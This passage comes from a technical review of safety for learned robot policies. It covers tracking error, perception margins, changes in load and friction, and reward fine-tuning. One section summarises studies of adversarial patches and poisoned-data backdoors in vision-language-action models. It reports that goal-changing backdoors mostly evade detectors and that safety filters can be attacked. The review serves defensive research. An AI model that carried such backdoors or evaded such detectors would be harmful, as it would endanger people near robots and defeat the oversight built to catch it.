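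Violations can also occur in the motion between two permitted chunks. When Amiri and colleagues ran vision-language-action models on a two-armed humanoid, consecutive chunks disagreed by up to 0.5 radians. At a joint 60 cm from the hand, a jump that large moves the hand about 30 cm. GlobMP can correct a policy's chunk by finding a smooth permitted curve close to it that starts from a prescribed position. The check is exact for limits on the joints, but for the position of a hand it relies on a linear approximation of how the joints move the hand.

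Yet robots don't follow their plans exactly. In one of Amiri and colleagues' experiments, every plan GlobMP returned was feasible at every instant, but only 95% of 100 episodes were safe. Across 400 episodes with four random seeds, 86.5% were safe. In another test, 10 of the 13 unsafe episodes contained only feasible plans, and Amiri and colleagues blame *tracking error*, the difference between the planned and the actual motion. They also had 12 small wheeled robots change places on a real floor, once on each of four maps with obstacles. No robot entered an obstacle, but four such runs are compatible with a violation rate of up to 53%.

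The remedies for tracking error also have drawbacks. For their test on a physical arm, Sayar and colleagues set the robot's dynamic limits to 5% of normal, because slow motion keeps the controller's errors small. PACS expands the region the robot might occupy by the largest assumed tracking error, so the robot must brake earlier. The guarantee fails if the real error is larger than assumed.

These margins must be added together. If the cup must stay 5 cm from the glass, the checks are 10 cm apart and the arm can stray 2 cm from its plan, the planner has to keep the cup at least 12 cm from the glass at every check. On a crowded table, there may be no route with that much room. DPCC's results are consistent with this trade-off. In the static scene, tightening lowered safe success from 90% to 70% for one of the three selection rules, and every failed run under that rule failed to reach the goal.

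## Wrong observations, attacks, changed conditions and further training

Premise 4 of the argument for safety by construction is that the other three premises remain true in deployment. This depends partly on whether the system's observations are accurate. The policy samples actions based on an observation, and a filter computes distances in an estimated scene. If the camera gives the wrong position for the glass, the policy samples actions suited to that position, and the filter keeps the cup away from that position instead of from the actual glass.

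### An obstacle in the wrong place

Suppose the rule is to stay at least 1 cm from the glass, and the vision system places the glass 2 cm further from the arm than it really is. A chunk that brings the cup to 1 cm from the estimated glass satisfies the rule but hits the real glass. Projection makes such chunks common because it moves forbidden chunks to the boundary of the permitted set, so every corrected sample can satisfy the rule and still hit the glass. The demonstrators' route, which stays 10 cm away, would tolerate the same error.

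Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured how much protection such errors cost. A simulated arm running $\pi_{0.5}$ worked near an object that it was supposed to leave alone. A barrier filter enclosed the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and tried to keep them apart from another ellipsoid around the hazard. In one test, the hazard moved up to 30 cm during the run. A run counted as a collision if the hazard shifted by more than 1 mm beyond its scripted motion. Each row of the table covers 624 runs:

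| Information about the hazard | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Position estimated once, at the start | 30.3% |
| Position estimated at the start, then tracked by camera | 22.4% |
| Exact shape and motion, taken from the simulator | 18.4% |

The theorem behind the filter assumes that the hazard is stationary and known exactly. In use, each corrected command satisfies the barrier condition only for the latest estimate of the hazard. Even with exact information, the collision rate was 18.4%, probably because the filter only approximates how the arm's links move, doesn't protect the upper arm, and executes the policy's original command when it finds no permitted one. In six runs with camera tracking, the model that names the hazard picked the wrong object, and the filter guarded against collisions with that object instead.

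With stationary hazards, the filter raised the share of runs that completed the task without a collision from 15.1% to 52.9%. The share that avoided the hazard but failed the task also rose, from 1.5% to 21.9%, but the overall success rate hardly changed, at 60.0% without the filter and 61.6% with it.

### Margins for perception error

The usual remedy is a margin large enough to cover the error. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the single estimated state with the set of all states consistent with the measurement. A command is acceptable only if it satisfies the barrier condition for every state in that set. Suppose the command sets the velocity $v$ directly, and the estimate $\hat x$ is wrong by at most $\epsilon$. Their sufficient condition then becomes

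$$\nabla h(\hat x)\cdot v + \alpha\,h(\hat x) \;\ge\; \epsilon\,\big(\alpha L_h + L_{\nabla h}\,\|v\|\big)$$

where $L_h$ and $L_{\nabla h}$ limit how fast $h$ and its gradient can change with the state. With $\epsilon = 0$, this is the ordinary barrier condition. The last term restricts fast motion, because an uncertain position also makes the direction away from the obstacle uncertain.

For a cup moving straight towards a glass under the 5 cm rule, with $\alpha = 1$ per second, the condition limits the approach speed to $\hat d - 5 - \epsilon$ centimetres per second, where $\hat d$ is the estimated distance and $\epsilon$ is the largest possible error in that estimate, both in centimetres. At an estimated 8 cm, the cup may approach at up to 3 cm per second if the estimate is exact and up to 1 cm per second if it could be 2 cm off. If it could be 4 cm off, the cup has to retreat.

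A margin can also absorb errors that nobody modelled. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the barrier value of a real delivery robot briefly became negative because of measurement noise and an inexact model. The barrier included extra distance, so the robot didn't hit anybody.

But margins take up space and can rule out every command. Suppose the cup is between two glasses, an estimated 6 cm from each, and the estimate could be off by 2 cm. The cup then has to move away from both glasses at once, so no command is permitted. Dean and colleagues note that designers often add a slack variable, which lets the controller violate the condition, with a large penalty, when no command satisfies it. The guarantee doesn't apply while the controller is using this slack.

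If nobody knows a firm limit on the error, conformal calibration can provide a statistical one. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses it to enlarge an ellipsoid around an obstacle until the ellipsoid contains the real obstacle with a chosen probability. In *KEPT*, Kim and Kim (2026) used laser scans that a ground robot recorded in smoke to calibrate a forbidden zone around walls. They aimed to cover at least 90% of the map cells that were actually too close to a wall. On new recordings, the zone covered 91.8% of these cells but took up 76.6% of the space. A fixed 30 cm buffer covered 56.5% of the unsafe cells and took up 26.4% of the space.

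The 90% is the chance that a given unsafe cell falls inside the zone, not the chance that a cell outside the zone is safe. In a narrow tunnel with 900 unsafe cells and 100 safe ones, a zone that covers 90% of the unsafe cells leaves out 90 of them. Even if it also leaves out all 100 safe cells, 90 of the 190 cells that look free, or 47%, are unsafe. Kim and Kim also point out that the planner chooses its route from the same faulty map, so the cells it visits are not a random sample. Their guarantee applies to a single cell at a single moment and doesn't give a bound for a whole flight.

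If the sensors completely miss an object, such as a wine glass, it doesn't appear on the map and has no forbidden zone, however wide the margin around detected objects is. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) simulates a laser scanner with an 18.8% miss rate for glass, a figure from earlier work.

### Heavier loads, worn brakes and slippery floors

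A robot can perceive the scene perfectly and still have the wrong model of its own motion. The car in the earlier braking example could slow down by 5 m/s per second. If wear reduces its braking to 4 m/s per second, it needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s, but the filter still lets it travel at that speed until it is 10 m from the wall, so it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

A learned policy can depend on a particular load even if nobody programmed that load into it. Many robot arms have a controller that acts like a spring, pulling the hand towards the commanded position. A weight makes the hand sag below that position, so demonstrators learn to aim above their target, and the policy copies them. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, 2.5 kg lowers the hand by about 5 cm and 5 kg by about 10 cm. A policy that learned to aim 5 cm too high with the lighter load will therefore carry the heavier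 one about 5 cm too low.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, tested this on a real Franka arm that had to pick up a dumbbell and put it down elsewhere. Their method compares the measured joint torques with those that a model of the arm predicts without a load. A small network learns to predict the extra force while the robot works, and the controller compensates for it. The success rates over 25 trials were:

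| Method | Weights in the demonstrations | 2.5 kg | 5 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 2.5 kg | 72% | 0% |
| Diffusion policy | 2.5 and 5 kg | 36% | 20% |
| Diffusion policy with IMPACT | 2.5 kg | 88% | 84% |

Adding demonstrations with the heavier dumbbell raised success at 5 kg only slightly and halved it at 2.5 kg, whereas correcting the forces worked at both weights. An arm that sags under a load can cause collisions, although a failed lift is not necessarily dangerous. *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control* (2026) tested an imitation policy for pouring with an unknown load of 0.85 kg. With a soft controller, the arm drifted off its path and hit the table, failing all three trials, but it succeeded in all three with a controller that adapted to the load.

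A safety filter can remain useful when its model is somewhat wrong, but its protection may be incomplete. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests a filter that assumes a friction coefficient of 1.0. When the true value was 0.85, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 of 16 obstacle layouts and the filtered system on none. At 0.70, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 layouts and the filtered system on 1, though a difference of this size could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$).

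Some policies also cope with changed conditions by themselves. *A Single Diffusion-Policy Controller for Multi-Task Block Pushing with Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2026) describes a diffusion policy trained by reinforcement learning that solved all 36 of its real-world pushing tasks, including some on floor mats and non-stick paper. So a change in friction doesn't always make a policy fail. But 36 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 8%, even if the tasks were independent and typical of later use.

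### Patches and poisoned data

An attacker can also cause wrong observations. Attacks on diffusion policies date back to at least 2024, and recent studies target vision-language-action models. These attacks often use a *patch*, a picture placed in the camera's view. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed patch on a real robot arm. Success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch designed to transfer between models cut average success in simulation from 98.25% to 5.75%.

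The patch can look natural. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made such patches, some without access to the policy's internals. Their average attack success rate on OpenVLA ranged from 79.3% to 100%, depending on the setting. The same measure was 23.5% with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, so the attack didn't cause all of these failures. The attack also worked on a real Franka arm.

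An attacker who can tamper with the training data can plant a *backdoor*, which leaves the policy behaving normally until a chosen trigger appears. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), the triggers were ordinary workshop objects. The policy performed well without a trigger, but with one present, a real arm carried out the attacker's motion in up to 10 of 10 runs. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) report in *SilentDrift* that their triggers cut the success rate of two policies, one of them a flow-matching model, by about 93%, using motions designed to stay within normal kinematic limits.

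### Whether attacked actions stay plausible

An attacker can make a harmful action the policy's most probable one by changing the observation with an adversarial patch or changing the policy with poisoned training data. A check based on the policy's own probabilities will then accept that action. A useful check needs an independent reference, such as a record of normal runs.

Even that may not be enough. *TMT* (2026) compared eleven detectors on backdoored versions of OpenVLA-OFT. The detectors learned from normal runs of three tasks and then had to recognise attacks during other tasks. One backdoor disrupted the robot's motion, and another made the robot pursue the attacker's goal through steps that each looked normal. ReDiffuser caught every run with the disruptive attack but only 15% of those with the changed goal. A component of the failure detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime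 for Generative Robot Policies* caught 5% of the runs with the changed goal. Another detector raised an alarm in 43% of both the changed-goal runs and the normal runs, so its alarms did not help tell them apart.

Much of the difficulty comes from unfamiliar tasks. When the detectors were trained on normal runs of every task, several of them caught most of the runs with a changed goal. On a new task, harmless behaviour also looks unusual, so a detector that flags anything unusual can't distinguish it from an attack.

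An enforced constraint helps here because it doesn't depend on how plausible an action is. If a patch makes the policy swing the cup at the glass, a filter with its own accurate sensors can still stop the arm. But the filter can't stop an attack whose goal breaks no rule, such as putting a medicine bottle within a child's reach. Filters can also be attacked themselves, and *Not an Accident* (2026) concludes that existing safety filters for humanoid robots have weaknesses that attackers can exploit to cause collisions.

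### Defences against backdoors and sampling errors

*TMT* proposes a detector that examines the policy's internal activations instead of its actions. It checks whether the representation of the input resembles those from normal runs and changes from layer to layer in the usual way. On unfamiliar tasks, the detector caught 83.4% of the runs with a changed goal and raised a false alarm in 8.6% of normal runs. At those rates, if an attacker interfered with one run in 1,000, only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine. In a small test on a real arm, the detector caught every attack without a false alarm.

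The same paper also tests a way to remove the backdoor. The method trains a copy of the policy to produce, when a trigger is present, the actions that the original produces without one. For three kinds of backdoor, the success rate with triggers present rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and the rate without triggers changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. However, the training needs observations that contain the trigger, so the defender has to find the trigger first.

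Another approach makes the sampler less sensitive to small errors. Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026), in *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, add a training penalty that encourages nearby sampling paths to converge. In a *contractive* process, two paths that start at $a_0$ and $a_0'$ satisfy

$$\|a_t - a_t'\| \;\le\; c\,e^{-\eta t}\,\|a_0 - a_0'\|$$

for some constant $c$ and a rate $\eta > 0$. With $c=1$ and $\eta=3$, one unit of sampling time shrinks the distance between the paths to 5% of its original value. Errors that arise early in sampling shrink in the same way.

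The contractive policy averaged 65.7 on a set of offline reinforcement learning tasks, compared with 61.2 for the best alternative. On a set of imitation tasks, the policy with the penalty had an average success rate of 90%, compared with 88% for a standard diffusion policy with the same type of network. The advantage on the reinforcement learning tasks was clearer when the policies were trained on only a tenth of the data.

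These gains concern imprecise sampling and scarce data, and the main experiments don't include attacks. The inequality compares two sampling paths for the *same* observation. If a patch changes the observation, contraction may make the policy produce the wrong action more consistently. Abyaneh and colleagues leave the effect of changes in the state to future work. They also warn that too strong a penalty can make the policy lose some of its modes, which is consistent with the theorem about smooth generators.

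### Training for reward

Engineers often train an imitation policy further to make it faster or more successful. Reinforcement learning does this by raising the probability of actions that earn more reward. To stop the policy from changing too much, designers can subtract a penalty for its divergence from the original policy $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\mu) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(a) \propto \mu(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

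PACT, the method of Wu and colleagues, aims for a policy of the same form, with penalties for safety violations in place of the reward. A reward that leaves out some harm can make the harmful action more likely. Suppose the original policy carries a kettle around a sleeping baby 99% of the time and takes a shortcut over the baby 1% of the time. The reward gives the shortcut one extra point for speed and includes nothing about the baby. With $\beta = 1$, the shortcut's share rises to 2.7%, and with $\beta = 0.2$ it rises to 60%. The policy is still on the data manifold, because a demonstrator once took the shortcut.

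Training on reward can also move a policy away from the data. Suppose the original policy gives some violent motion a probability of one in a million, and a critic wrongly scores it 3 points above everything else. With $\beta = 0.2$, the exponential factor is about 3.3 million, and the motion's probability rises to 77%. Offline methods keep a policy close to its dataset because of this extrapolation problem.

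*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) reports that diffusion policies explore near the data manifold during fine-tuning. A conventional policy explores by adding random noise to its finished actions, which can push them off the manifold. A diffusion policy can instead vary the noise during sampling, and the remaining denoising steps then pull the action back towards familiar ones. Staying near the manifold should make training more stable and waste fewer trials on useless motions.

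This is a good argument about how exploration begins, but it gives little assurance about the policy that training produces. Each update changes the network that pulls actions back, so the region it pulls them towards can move. Wu and colleagues found that even training against safety violations pushed the policy into unfamiliar states when the penalties were weighted too heavily. Exploring near the manifold will also find the shortcut over the baby if that shortcut is on the manifold.

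Later evidence shows that reward training can work well, but not that it is safe. The block-pushing policy learned from reward and coped with changed friction, but its test measured task success rather than safety. PACT improved safety, but by penalising specific violations. Further training on harmless demonstrations can also increase risk, as it made $\pi_{0.5}$ cause harm more often in the household tests by Chang and colleagues.

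An enforced constraint keeps a reward-trained policy inside the permitted set, but the reward may push it to the edge of that set. If the demonstrators kept 10 cm from the glass and the reward favours short paths, training will tend to move the route inwards until it reaches the 5 cm limit. A 2 cm error in the glass's observed position can then reduce the real distance to 3 cm, compared with 8 cm on the original route. Tests of the original policy don't cover the new route, so engineers have to test again after retraining, with realistic observation errors.
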